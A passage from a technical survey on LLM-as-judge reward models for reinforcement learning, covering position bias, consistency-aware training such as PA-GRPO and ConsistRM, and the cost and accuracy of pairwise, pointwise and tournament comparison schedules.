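On PPE, showing both orders barely improved consistency, while the stricter reward reduced the share of verdicts that changed with the order by 8.1 percentage points. On JudgeBench, most of the improvement came from the training data.

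The stricter reward did not make individual calls more accurate on PPE. Averaged over the two orders, accuracy was 58.8% without it and 58.3% with it. The share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose by 4.8 points, so roughly 3 points of the 8.1-point gain in consistency came from pairs that the judge now got wrong in both orders.

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise judge on the same pairs. It scores each answer separately and receives a reward of 1 if the better answer gets the higher score. On PPE, it ranked 53.8% of pairs correctly and tied on 9.4%, while the pairwise judge scored 43.9%. Much of this gap comes from how the measure counts indecision. With ties broken at random, the pointwise judge is right 58.5% of the time, almost the same as the pairwise judge's average over the two orders. Pointwise training therefore removes position bias without a clear loss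 of accuracy here, but the judge's scores still vary with the template and between repeated runs.

### One comparison group for both orders

GRPO normally compares the judge's attempts at one prompt with each other, and the same pair of answers in swapped order counts as a different prompt. *J4R* (2025) trains judges with Equivalent Initial State GRPO, which treats prompts that differ only in order as equivalent starting points. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) groups attempts across orders and adds a reward for consistency. Its method, PA-GRPO, has three parts.

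For each training pair of answers, X and Y, the judge receives one prompt with X first and one with Y first, and writes eight verdicts for each prompt. The software translates the letters in the verdicts back into answers, because "A" means X in one prompt and Y in the other. All 16 verdicts form one permutation group. For multiple-choice questions with four options, the method uses five arrangements: the four cyclic shifts and the reversed list.

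**The consistency reward.** A correct verdict earns 1 and an incorrect one earns −1, with small adjustments for length and format. The software then pairs the first verdict on one prompt with the first on the other, the second with the second, and so on. If both verdicts in a pair favor the same answer, each gains λ. Otherwise, each loses λ. The default is λ = 1.

**The shared baseline.** The advantage uses the mean and standard deviation of the whole group. With t for the order and i for the sample,

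$$A^{(t,i)} = \frac{r^{(t,i)} - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{t=1}^{2}\sum_{i=1}^{8} r^{(t,i)} .$$

If σ is close to zero, the method sets all the advantages to zero so that it doesn't magnify noise.

An example with four verdicts per order shows why the last two parts belong together. X is the better answer. The judge picks it all four times when it comes first, but only once when it comes second. Leaving out length and format, the advantages are:

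| Reward and baseline | X first (four right) | X second (one right, three wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, separate baselines (plain GRPO) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Accuracy, shared baseline | 0.77, 0.77, 0.77, 0.77 | 0.77, −1.29, −1.29, −1.29 |
| Accuracy and consistency, separate baselines | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Accuracy and consistency, shared baseline (PA-GRPO) | 1.44, 0.16, 0.16, 0.16 | 1.44, −1.12, −1.12, −1.12 |

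In the third row, training discourages three correct verdicts because their partners were wrong. With the shared baseline, those verdicts keep a small positive advantage, and the wrong ones are discouraged more strongly. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues tested the parts separately on Llama-3.1-8B. On MT-Bench, a judge trained with plain GRPO was right in both orders on 65.4% of pairs. Adding only the consistency reward raised this to 66.5%, adding only the shared baseline raised it to 67.8%, and adding both raised it to 71.7%.

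The weight λ decides how far agreement can outweigh correctness. Let q be the chance that the judge picks the better answer in the other order. On average, a right verdict then earns more than a wrong one by

$$2\,[\,1 + \lambda(2q-1)\,].$$

At λ = 1 this is 4q, which is never negative. At λ = 2 it is negative whenever q is below one quarter, so a judge that is usually wrong in one order would get more reward by being wrong in the other as well. This fits the measurements on MT-Bench, where increasing λ from 1 to 2 raised Llama's consistency from 88.0% to 88.6% but lowered the share it got right in both orders from 71.7% to 70.5%.

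*FairJudge* (2026) also uses GRPO with consistency rewards in the last stage of training its judge. In the stage before, the judge learns from pairs of better and worse judgments.

### How much PA-GRPO adds to plain GRPO

The plain GRPO baseline was trained on the same pairs in both orders, but as unrelated prompts and without the consistency reward. In the table, "accuracy" is the average over the two orders, "consistent" is the share of pairs that got the same verdict in both orders, and "right twice" is the share that got the correct verdict in both.

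| Judge | MT-Bench: accuracy | Consistent | Right twice | JudgeBench: accuracy | Consistent | Right twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 59.6 | 25.2 | 22.2 | 35.0 | 34.8 | 6.1 |
| Untrained, reasoning first | 68.7 | 68.2 | 58.0 | 39.0 | 48.5 | 17.1 |
| GRPO | 75.7 | 80.6 | 65.4 | 48.2 | 56.1 | 28.2 |
| PA-GRPO | 77.6 | 88.0 | 71.7 | 57.1 | 58.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 71.2 | 56.3 | 49.4 | 43.9 | 45.5 | 16.5 |
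| GRPO | 78.1 | 82.5 | 69.3 | 50.4 | 62.6 | 34.8 |
| PA-GRPO | 78.8 | 86.4 | 72.0 | 60.1 | 70.0 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 78.5 | 83.4 | 70.3 | 55.4 | 62.1 | 29.7 |
| GRPO | 81.0 | 90.6 | 73.7 | 61.4 | 74.2 | 45.1 |
| PA-GRPO | 81.4 | 91.6 | 74.8 | 59.4 | 75.2 | 43.4 |

PA-GRPO raised Llama's consistency on MT-Bench from 25.2% to 88.0%, but plain GRPO also raised it to 80.6%. The starting figure is unusually low because the untrained judge answered without reasoning. Asking it to reason first raised its consistency to 68.2% without training. The PA-GRPO judge was still consistent on 85.5% of pairs when it answered without reasoning, while correcting the untrained judge's probabilities with CalibraEval raised its consistency only to 42.1%.

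Across three models and four judging benchmarks, judges trained with PA-GRPO were more consistent than those trained with GRPO in all 12 comparisons, and correct in both orders more often in 11. The rate of being correct in both orders was higher by an average of 5.3 points for Qwen3-8B, 3.7 for Llama and 1.3 for Qwen3-32B, the largest model, which had the least inconsistency left to remove.

### Consistent and wrong

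A judge that always prefers the longer answer is perfectly consistent when the answers swap places, but it can be wrong half of the time. Consistency counts the pairs that a judge gets right in both orders and the pairs it gets wrong in both orders, so an increase in either can raise it. Subtracting the share of pairs right in both orders from the share judged consistently gives the share wrong in both orders.

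For Qwen3-32B on JudgeBench, PA-GRPO raised consistency by one point over GRPO, but accuracy fell from 61.4% to 59.4%. The share of pairs judged correctly in both orders fell from 45.1% to 43.4%, and the share judged wrongly in both rose from 29.1% to 31.8%. Measuring only consistency would have made this look like an improvement, though the differences are small enough to be chance.

Llama's results on MT-Bench are better, but the share of pairs it got wrong in both orders rose from 10.2% for the untrained judge with reasoning to 15.2% after GRPO and 16.3% after PA-GRPO. These errors matter more in reinforcement learning than verdicts that change with the order, because order averaging can't remove them, and if they follow some feature of the text, the policy can learn to produce that feature.

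The rewards themselves allow this. The table adds up what the two verdicts in a match earn, with λ = 1.

| Verdicts in the two orders | Accuracy only | J1's strict reward | PA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| One right | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Both wrong | −2 | 0 | 0 |

J1's strict reward is the same whether the judge is wrong in one order or both. PA-GRPO gives a higher reward for two wrong verdicts than for one right and one wrong. This is tolerable as long as the labels are good and the judge can learn to be right, because two right verdicts still get the highest reward. On pairs too hard for the judge, both rewards favour picking the same answer in both orders over always picking the same position, and a guess that stays the same when the order changes has to depend on something in the answers.

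Accuracy in both orders is therefore the figure to read when choosing a judge. Ordinary accuracy gives half credit for each verdict that changes, so it can't tell a slot habit from a guess based on the text. The figures are linked by

$$\text{right twice} = \text{accuracy} - \frac{1 - \text{consistency}}{2},$$

which also serves as a check on published results. Llama's accuracy of 57.1% on JudgeBench after PA-GRPO fails it, because the other two figures allow at most 53.3%. Qwen3-32B's accuracies there are also about 3.5 points too high for both methods, perhaps because unreadable outputs were counted differently. PA-GRPO's deficit of about two points remains either way.

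### Labels and positions

Swapping two answers usually changes both their positions and their labels, since the answer that moves from first to second place also changes from "A" to "B". Zheng, Yuan and colleagues tested the two changes separately on the Llama judge after PA-GRPO training. In one test, they swapped the letters but left the answers in place, and in the other, they swapped the answers' positions but let each keep its letter. The table gives the consistency of the verdicts.

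| Benchmark | Only the labels change | Only the positions change | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 92.2% | 85.1% | 88.0% |
| JudgeBench | 79.0% | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| RewardBench | 87.5% | 82.0% | 82.7% |
| PreferenceBench | 62.8% | 66.9% | 87.2% |

On the first three benchmarks, the remaining bias comes more from position than from the letter labels. On JudgeBench, moving the answers changed more than half of the verdicts. The usual swap changed fewer, probably because the effects of label and position partly cancelled each other out.

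The pattern reverses on PreferenceBench, where consistency was much lower when only one of the two changed, and accuracy fell from 86.2% to about 75%. In training, the answer labelled A always came first, so both special tests used a layout that was new to the judge. A developer should keep the training prompts' layout when using the judge. Rewording the instructions did less harm. With a substantially rewritten prompt, a measure of uneven performance between the two labels on MT-Bench rose only from 0.019 to 0.025, compared with 0.364 before training.

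### Learning from the judge's own agreement

All of these methods need a label for which answer is better. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Baidu, derives that label from the judge's own verdicts. The judge evaluates each pair eight times. *ConsistRM* averages the eight verdicts, adds the average of the labels it assigned to the same pair earlier in training, and takes the sign of the sum as the new label. Verdicts that match the label earn a reward of 1, and the others earn −1. If the sum is zero, the pair earns no reward. Matching verdicts whose written critiques most resemble the rest earn a bonus of 0.1.

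The table shows the share of pairs that Qwen3-4B judged correctly in both orders.

| Training | RewardBench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 50.0% | 59.9% |
| GRPO with human labels | 71.4% | 51.1% | 61.3% |
| ConsistRM | 74.2% | 56.1% | 65.2% |

ConsistRM gained 5.3 points, compared with 1.4 for ordinary reinforcement learning on human labels. The gain is surprising because ConsistRM's reward never compares the two orders, and a judge that always picked the first slot would agree with itself perfectly. Liang and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that ordinary training teaches shallow associations on hard pairs, while ConsistRM's labels suit the judge better.

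Removing the memory of earlier labels lowered Qwen3-8B's average over five benchmarks from 73.5 to 70.4, slightly below the untrained model's 70.9. With the memory, the share of labels that agreed with people's preferences rose from 80% to 91.5% during training. Liang and colleagues did use human labels, though, to drop the pairs that the judge already got right all eight times.

They also took majority votes of up to 16 samples. For the untrained judge, more votes gave unstable gains. After ordinary training, the gains were steady but small. After ConsistRM, they kept growing as votes were added, until the 4-billion-parameter judge matched an 8-billion-parameter one. Because voting amplifies a judge's usual verdict, right or wrong, developers should check on labelled pairs that extra samples help their judge before paying for them.

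### One training run or two calls every time

Training a judge takes a fixed amount of compute, while judging in both orders adds one call to every comparison. Suppose a developer trains on 22,000 pairs, as in *J1*, with eight verdicts in each order. One pass generates 352,000 verdicts. If the policy's training compares 2,048 answers per step with a reference, judging in both orders adds 2,048 calls per step, which reaches the same total after 172 steps. If updating the judge's weights triples the compute needed to train it, the two are equal after a little over 500 steps. When several runs share the judge, each run needs fewer steps to reach that point.

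A developer who would train the judge anyway can also train it for consistency with little extra work. PA-GRPO had the same training budget as its GRPO baseline, and the extra work is a different calculation on the same verdicts.

Trained judges still need to see the answers in both orders. After training with J1's strict reward, the 8-billion-parameter judge changed 26% to 29% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped. Qwen3-32B, after PA-GRPO, changed 8% on MT-Bench and 25% on JudgeBench. RRM-7B was also trained for judging, yet its accuracy on one benchmark moved by 46 points in the tests by Xu and colleagues. NVIDIA trained its judge on both orders and still places each answer once in each slot when it computes rewards.

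Judging in both orders is most useful when the developer can't retrain the judge. Order affects some of these judges much more than others. *BayesJudge* estimated a slot effect for Claude Haiku 4.5 about 20 times as large as the one for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both orders are also needed when the policy's answers are closer in quality than the pairs used to train the judge. J1's artificial pairs contrast a good answer with a deliberately flawed one, so a judge trained on them may be less steady on 16 similar answers from one policy. Its steadiness can also change as the policy improves, which is a reason to repeat the swap test on fresh answers during the run.

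If training has brought the slot bonus close to zero, swapping the answers for the second call helps no more than repeating the first call, and rewording the prompt may help more. But if a developer already makes two calls per pair, swapping the answers requires no extra compute.

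## Which comparisons to pay for within a group of answers

Judging a pair in both orders doubles the number of judge calls, but the number of pairs has a larger effect on the total. A group of 16 answers contains 120 pairs, so a developer has to choose which pairs to compare, or score the answers one at a time.

### Counting the calls

Pointwise scoring takes one call per answer, or 16 for the group. Comparing every pair in both orders takes 16 × 15 = 240 calls. A cheaper design picks one answer as the pivot and compares each of the other 15 with it in both orders, which takes 30. For N answers, the numbers of calls are

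$$\text{pointwise: } N, \qquad \text{all pairs: } N(N-1), \qquad \text{pivot: } 2(N-1).$$

Each training step for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano uses 128 questions. Judging one step takes 2,048 calls with pointwise scoring, 3,840 with the pivot design and 30,720 with all pairs. Doubling the group to 32 answers roughly doubles the number of calls for pointwise and pivot judging, but quadruples it for all pairs.

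### What a call count leaves out

Calls differ in length. Suppose the instructions, rubric and question take 1,000 tokens, each answer takes another 1,000, and the judge writes 1,500 tokens of reasoning per call. The table shows the token totals for one group of 16 answers.

| Design | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens read with caching | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 16 | 32,000 | 17,000 | 24,000 |
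| Pivot, both orders | 30 | 90,000 | 47,000 | 45,000 |
| All pairs, both orders | 240 | 720,000 | 257,000 | 360,000 |

The software running the judge can cache its work on the start of a prompt and reuse it for other prompts that begin with the same text, so the template should put the instructions, rubric and question before the answers. When the pivot is the first answer, 15 calls can share its text as well. Repeated samples of one prompt share the whole prompt. Caching doesn't reduce the amount of reasoning the judge writes, and output tokens usually cost more than input tokens.

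The judge may also be much larger than the policy. NVIDIA's judge uses about 22 billion parameters per token and the policy, Nemotron 3 Nano, uses about 3 billion, so each judge token takes roughly seven times as much computation.

Judging can delay training too. Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, built a judge for generated images and ran it on a separate server, so that it could score finished images while the policy made more. If a step has K batches, each taking time t_g to generate and t_r to judge, then

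$$T_{\text{in turn}} = K(t_g + t_r), \qquad T_{\text{overlapped}} = t_g + t_r + (K-1)\max(t_g, t_r).$$

If each of ten batches takes 60 seconds to generate and 40 seconds to judge, overlapping the two steps cuts the total time from 1,000 seconds to 640. But switching from pointwise scoring to all pairs in both orders on the same hardware makes judging take 15 times as long, or 600 seconds per batch. The overlapped total is then 6,060 seconds, and the policy is idle for most of it.

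Pointwise scoring is the easiest to overlap with generation, because the judge can start on each answer as soon as the policy finishes it. A comparison can't start until both answers are finished, and in some schedules the next pair also depends on the result of the last comparison.

### Ways to choose the pairs

Aggarwal and colleagues define an exhaustive design and a pivot design, and both run every comparison in both orders. In the exhaustive design, an answer's reward is its average score over the 2(N − 1) calls in which it appears. In the pivot design, the pivot is a random answer from the group. Every other answer's reward is the average of its two scores against the pivot, and the pivot's reward is its average score over all the calls. Their groups of eight take 56 calls in the exhaustive design, 14 in the pivot design and 8 with pointwise scoring. They describe pointwise scoring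 as the most efficient and exhaustive comparison as the strongest comparative signal. They trained pointwise judges for their main mathematics experiments.

The shared pivot makes the other answers' rewards comparable. If the judge scores an answer higher when its opponent is weak, every non-pivot answer gets the same benefit from a weak pivot. But the judge never compares two non-pivot answers directly. If the pivot is much worse than the rest, they may all get near-perfect scores.

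NVIDIA chose a circular schedule for Nemotron 3 Nano. The judge compares answer 1 with answer 2, answer 2 with answer 3, and so on, ending with answer 16 and answer 1. This takes 16 calls, the same number as pointwise scoring. Each answer gets one score in the first position and one in the second, so a constant bonus for either position cancels out.

A circular schedule works much worse if the judge returns only winners. Suppose four answers deserve scores of 8, 6, 7 and 5, in that order around the circle. The 8 and the 7 each beat both neighbours, and the 6 and the 5 each lose twice, so the rewards can't separate the best answer from the second best. If the order were 8, 7, 6, 5, the best answer would win twice, the middle two would win once each and the worst would never win. Numerical scores reduce this dependence on neighbours, but only to the extent that the judge scores each answer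 on its own merits.

For Nemotron-Cascade 2, a later model built on the same base model, NVIDIA went back to comparing all pairs to get better training signals. With 128 questions and 16 answers each, one call per pair makes 15,360 calls per step, 7.5 times as many as the circular schedule. This stage of training lasted only about 30 steps and so took roughly 460,000 calls, enough for 225 steps with the circular schedule. NVIDIA did not publish a test of one schedule against the other, so we can't tell from its choice how much the extra comparisons helped.

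Swiss-style schedules, borrowed from chess tournaments, pair answers with similar records. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, used one to train coding agents. Software tests decide whether an attempt passes, and the policy itself then compares attempts that had the same test result. With fewer than five attempts, it compares all pairs. With n attempts, where n is at least five, the number of rounds is

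$$T = \min\big(\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 2,\; n-1\big),$$

and each round has at most n/2 comparisons. Eight attempts need 5 × 4 = 20 comparisons instead of 28, and 16 would need 48 instead of 120. For six attempts, the formula gives 15, which is every pair.

Wu and colleagues call the judge once for each pair they compare, in random order, and ask it to rate its preference as slight, clear or strong. They then fit a Bradley–Terry model, which accounts for the strength of each attempt's opponents. Attempts within half a standard deviation of the average get no extra reward, so small, possibly accidental differences have no direct effect. This raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, from 31.0% to 33.2%. Random rewards within the same range left it at 30.9%, so the comparisons carried information. They did not test a run with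 all pairs, so the effect of skipping some is unknown.

Chen and colleagues ranked their therapist models with four Swiss rounds and reported that the rankings were highly consistent with those from comparing all pairs, at about half the cost. This may not carry over to answers in a training group, because each answer is a single text that may be judged once or twice per opponent, while a model can be tested in many conversations.

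In seeded elimination, a pivot round first gives every answer a provisional rank. The highest-ranked answer is then compared with the lowest-ranked, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on, and each loser drops out. The table compares the schedules for 16 answers. The last column counts the rounds that must run one after another.

| Schedule | Calls per group | Calls per step | Rounds in sequence |
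|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 16 | 2,048 | 1 |
| Circular, one call per pair | 16 | 2,048 | 1 |
| Pivot, both orders | 30 | 3,840 | 1 |
| Swiss, one call per pair | 48 | 6,144 | 6 |
| Seeded elimination, both orders | 60 | 7,680 | 5 |
| All pairs, one call per pair | 120 | 15,360 | 1 |
| All pairs, both orders | 240 | 30,720 | 1 |

With enough hardware, all pairs can finish sooner than a Swiss schedule, because all 120 calls can run at once.

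### ArenaRL: five schedules in training

*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares five schedules by training a policy with each. The policies, built on Qwen3-8B, plan trips, do web research or write long texts. For the first two tasks, the judge reads the policy's reasoning and tool use as well as its final answer.

They argue that pointwise scores bunch together as a policy improves, say between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1, until the noise in the scores is about as large as the differences between answers. To show this, they scored one group of answers once to measure the spread, then scored each answer repeatedly to measure the noise. The two standard deviations were comparable.

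The problem may be worse than it sounds, because the spread from a single round already includes the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation 80% as large as the observed spread, it accounts for 64% of the variance, which leaves 36% for true differences and gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.56. However, the demonstration uses the answers to one example question, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

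ArenaRL's remedy is to compare answers in pairs, with order averaging, and use only their final ranks as rewards. Each comparison therefore costs two calls. The schedules work as follows:

- **Round-robin.** Every answer meets every other, and the share of wins decides the rank.
- **Anchor.** Every answer meets one that the policy wrote at temperature zero. This is a pivot design with a fixed rule for choosing the pivot.
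- **Seeded single elimination.** The anchor comparisons set the seeds for a knockout tournament. Answers that survive longer rank higher, and average scores separate those that lose in the same round.
- **Double elimination.** An answer drops out after two losses. The first pairings are random.
- **Swiss.** Answers with equal records meet for about log₂ N rounds. Total wins decide the rank, together with the number of wins that an answer's opponents achieved.

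The table shows the costs for groups of eight answers and the results on 250 travel-planning questions. The win rate is the share of answers, excluding ties, that two judges preferred to a reference answer from a strong commercial model.

| Schedule | Comparisons | Judge calls | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | – | 16.4% |
| Anchor | 7 | 14 | 27.8% |
| Swiss | 12 | 24 | 28.3% |
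| Double elimination | 14 | 28 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 28 | 32.5% |
| Round-robin | 28 | 56 | 32.9% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that seeded elimination ranks answers almost as accurately as round-robin with half the comparisons. The win rates are only indirect evidence for this, because they measure the trained policies, not the rankings. With 250 questions, a win rate near 30% has a standard error of about 3 points. The 0.4-point gap between seeded elimination and round-robin is therefore well within chance variation, and even the 5-point gap between anchor and round-robin could be chance. All five schedules clearly improved the policy. Double elimination and Swiss may have done worse because neither used seeding.

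The main experiments used seeded elimination, with 16 answers per question for travel and writing and 8 for research. The baseline runs used pointwise scores with either GRPO or GSPO, a variant that computes the probability ratio for a whole answer instead of each token.

| Training | Travel, win rate | Research, win rate | Research, valid answers | Writing, average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 16.4% | 16.7% | 32% | 72.2 |
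| GRPO, pointwise | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% | 73.6 |
| GSPO, pointwise | 17.2% | 25.2% | 21% | 73.0 |
| ArenaRL | 41.8% | 64.3% | 99% | 80.3 |

These are large gains, but the comparison changes several things at once. The pointwise judge saw only the final answer, whereas ArenaRL's judge also saw the steps that led to it. ArenaRL used 60 calls for each group of 16 answers, while scoring each answer once would take 16. The research win rates count only valid answers, so GRPO's is based on 17 answers out of 100. Qwen3-Max supplied the rewards and was one of the two judges in the final test, although the test verdicts agreed with people's 73.9% of the time.

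Group size had a larger effect than the schedule. The travel win rate was 20.8% with 2 answers per question, 32.5% with 8 and 41.8% with 16. Going from 8 to 16 added 9.3 points and raised the number of judge calls from 28 to 60. An anchor schedule with 16 answers would need only 30 calls, about the same as seeded elimination with 8. Zhang and colleagues did not test that combination, but it might be the better use of the calls if generating the policy's answers takes little compute.

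### Running a tournament more than once

A knockout tournament can eliminate a good answer after one bad verdict. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore shuffles the answers, repeats the tournament and adds up the rounds each answer wins. The researchers used it to train Qwen2.5-7B to write research reports, with eight answers per question and Qwen2.5-72B as the judge.

They tried two tournament formats. In the first, the judge compares two answers at a time and one advances, so a tournament of eight answers takes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 calls. In the second, the judge reads four answers at once and picks two, which takes 2 + 1 = 3 calls. The table shows scores on Deep Research Bench after one and two passes through the training data.

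| Tournaments per question | Pairs: calls | After one pass | After two | Groups of four: calls | After one pass | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 42.4 | 50.2 | 3 | 48.8 | 53.1 |
| 2 | 14 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 6 | 50.0 | 53.6 |
| 3 | 21 | 52.3 | 47.8 | 9 | 42.6 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 28 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 12 | 49.9 | 50.3 |
| 8 | 56 | 47.0 | 53.8 | 24 | 41.2 | 55.1 |

Comparing all 28 pairs once gave 46.3 after one pass and 50.6 after two. Three pairwise tournaments need 21 calls instead of 28 and took 67.8 hours instead of 88.6.

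More judging did not reliably help. With groups of four, two tournaments gave 53.6 after the second pass, three gave 46.0 and eight gave 55.1. No property of the reward explains this pattern, so much of it is probably variation between training runs. Yang and colleagues emphasise the best of their ten settings, which beat comparing all pairs by 4.5 points. The ten settings average 51.8, only about one point better than comparing all pairs.

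The most surprising result came from a single tournament in groups of four, which scored 53.1 with the fewest judge calls. It takes 3 calls per question, though each prompt holds four long answers. Pointwise rewards gave mixed results. Training on one overall score per answer ended at 32.1, the same as the untrained policy. GDPO, a variant of GRPO for rewards with several parts, used separate scores for the rubric's criteria and ended at 50.7, the same level as comparing all pairs. How the software combines the scores can therefore matter as much as whether the judge compares answers. The training judge also graded the final reports, so some of these differences may reflect its own preferences.

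### The case for scoring answers one at a time

Bai and colleagues considered pairwise rewards but decided against them, partly because the models' preferences were inconsistent. When they showed three general-purpose models pairs of images in both orders, the preferred image changed on 25.5% of pairs for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 44.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 54.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. Random guessing would change it on 50% of pairs, so the last model was no more consistent than chance. Its accuracy was 51.3% in one order and 51.5% in the other, so comparing accuracy between orders would not have revealed the inconsistency.

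Bai and colleagues chose pointwise scoring partly because it takes fewer calls to the judge. They trained several image models with 24 images per prompt, which takes 24 calls to score pointwise, but 276 to compare every pair in one order and 552 in both. They acknowledge that comparing fewer pairs would reduce the number of calls, but point out that an image's reward would then depend on which other images it was compared with.

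The objection that an answer's score depends on which answers it is compared with is strongest for circular and knockout schedules. It is weaker for a pivot, because all the other answers are compared with the same one. The objection about the number of judge calls applies mainly to comparing all pairs, since a pivot in both orders takes only 46 calls for 24 images. Averaging over both orders can cancel much of the inconsistency, but no schedule can correct for a judge whose verdicts are close to guesses.

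The weakness of pointwise scoring is that it can produce many ties. In the same experiments, Qwen3.5-9B scored images separately before it was trained as a judge, and it gave equal scores to 40.9% of the pairs in one benchmark and 56.6% in another. Bai and colleagues then trained it on about 48,000 scored examples, followed by about 4,000 pairs with a known preference. Ties fell to 12.2% and 20.7%. If a tie counts as half right, accuracy rose from 54.6% to 68.4% on the first benchmark and from 53.5% to 63.9% on the second.

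Their judge thus learns from comparisons in a single training run, then scores one image at a time during policy training. Whitehouse and colleagues' results for text support this approach, because their trained pointwise and pairwise judges were about equally accurate once ties were broken at random. Pairwise calls are easier to justify when the developer can't train the judge and it gives many answers the same score.

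### Spending a fixed number of calls

Suppose a developer can make about 32 calls for each group of 16 answers, and each call returns an estimated gap in quality between two of them. The error in that estimate has three independent parts. Repeat noise has a variance of 0.4, and a slot bonus that differs between pairs has a variance of 0.2. The third part, with a variance of 0.4, is specific to the pair and stays the same in both orders and on every repeat.

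Another kind of error affects an answer in every comparison, such as when a judge gives it too much credit for its headings. The last two columns of the table show the total error variance in the gap between two answers when this error adds 0.2 and when it adds 2.

| Use of the budget | Calls | Error variance, small answer error | Error variance, large answer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivot, one call per pair | 15 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
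| More samples: pivot, same order twice | 30 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Second order: pivot, both orders | 30 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| More opponents: four per answer, one call per pair | 32 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Stronger judge: pivot, one call per pair at twice the price | 15 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

In the pivot rows, the gap between two answers other than the pivot is the difference between two comparisons, so the errors of both add up. For the row with four opponents, one can number the answers from 0 to 15 in binary and pair those whose numbers differ in exactly one digit, which makes 32 pairs. A least-squares fit to the 32 gaps then gives the 16 scores. The variance of the gap between two scores is, on average, 0.57 times that of a single comparison, plus the error that stays with each answer across its comparisons. If each answer comes first in two of its four comparisons, a constant slot bonus cancels.

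With these numbers, judging a pair in the second order helps more than sampling the same order again, because it also removes the slot error. Comparing against new opponents helps even more, because it averages out the error specific to each pairing. Using the pivot in both orders would become the better choice only if the slot bonus varied between pairs with a variance above about 1.3, which is over three times the repeat noise.

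Adding opponents can't correct an answer error, which affects the same answer in every comparison. In the last row, the stronger judge costs twice as much per call and halves the variance of every kind of error. It does worse than adding opponents when the answer error is small and better when that error is large. A stronger judge doesn't have to be larger. Aggarwal and colleagues got better policies from a 32-billion-parameter judge that they had trained on the policy's own answers than from a prompted GPT-OSS-120B.

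The same number of calls could instead give every answer two pointwise scores. Whether these are better than 32 comparisons depends on how noisy the judge is in each format, which a developer can measure before training. Judging 50 groups of 16 answers in all pairs and both orders takes 12,000 calls, and doing it twice takes 24,000, still fewer than one training step with that schedule. Scoring the same answers twice pointwise adds 1,600 calls. The developer can then replay a pivot, circular or knockout schedule using the first set of pairwise verdicts and check how closely the resulting advantages match those from the full second set. This test shows how much of the judge's full ranking a schedule with fewer comparisons recovers, but the developer also needs some human labels to find out whether that ranking is right.

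## Whether steadier judging trains better models

Swapping the answers, sampling the judge several times and comparing more pairs all make verdicts steadier. A developer pays for the extra calls to get a better policy, which requires three things to hold:

1. Steadier verdicts are more accurate.
2. More accurate verdicts make better rewards.
3. Better rewards train better policies.

Each of these is often true, but training experiments have found exceptions to all of them.

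### Steady verdicts and accurate verdicts

Suppose a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts and is right about item i with probability pᵢ, independently on each call. Its accuracy α is the average of pᵢ, and the chance that two calls agree is

$$1 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\,p(1-p)\,] \;\ge\; 1 - 2\alpha(1-\alpha).$$

If a judge is 95% accurate, two of its calls agree at least 90.5% of the time, so an accurate judge has to be fairly steady. But steadiness doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a judge whose calls agree 90% of the time can be anywhere from about 5% to 95% accurate.

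Removing an order effect can make a judge much more accurate. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) read a 27-billion-parameter judge's verdicts from its token probabilities. When they used one order of the options instead of averaging over both, its accuracy fell by 5.4 points on the PPE benchmark and 8.8 points on RM-Bench. But consistency can improve without any gain in accuracy, as it did on PPE under Whitehouse and colleagues' strict reward for judges.

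### Less accurate ratings that trained better policies

Zhang, Li and colleagues measured the quality of a judge's verdicts and of the policies trained on them. They used GRPO, with groups of eight answers, to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B to answer medical or scientific questions. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B. In the standard format, it assessed each criterion in a question's rubric in a separate call, writing a critique before answering true or false. The researchers changed one feature of this format at a time.

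GPT-OSS-120B, which supplied no rewards, graded the trained policies on two test sets per field. With two policies, two judges and four test sets, there are 16 comparisons for each change. The 16 results are not all independent, because each trained policy was graded on two test sets.

The table shows average test scores after training with true/false verdicts and, after the arrow, with ratings from 0 to 10.

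| Policy | Judge | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.140 → 0.139 | 0.266 → 0.255 | 0.371 → 0.400 | 0.302 → 0.333 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.158 → 0.164 | 0.280 → 0.285 | 0.383 → 0.402 | 0.334 → 0.349 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.260 → 0.252 | 0.313 → 0.315 | 0.558 → 0.555 | 0.516 → 0.505 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.261 → 0.269 | 0.321 → 0.326 | 0.557 → 0.589 | 0.522 → 0.520 |

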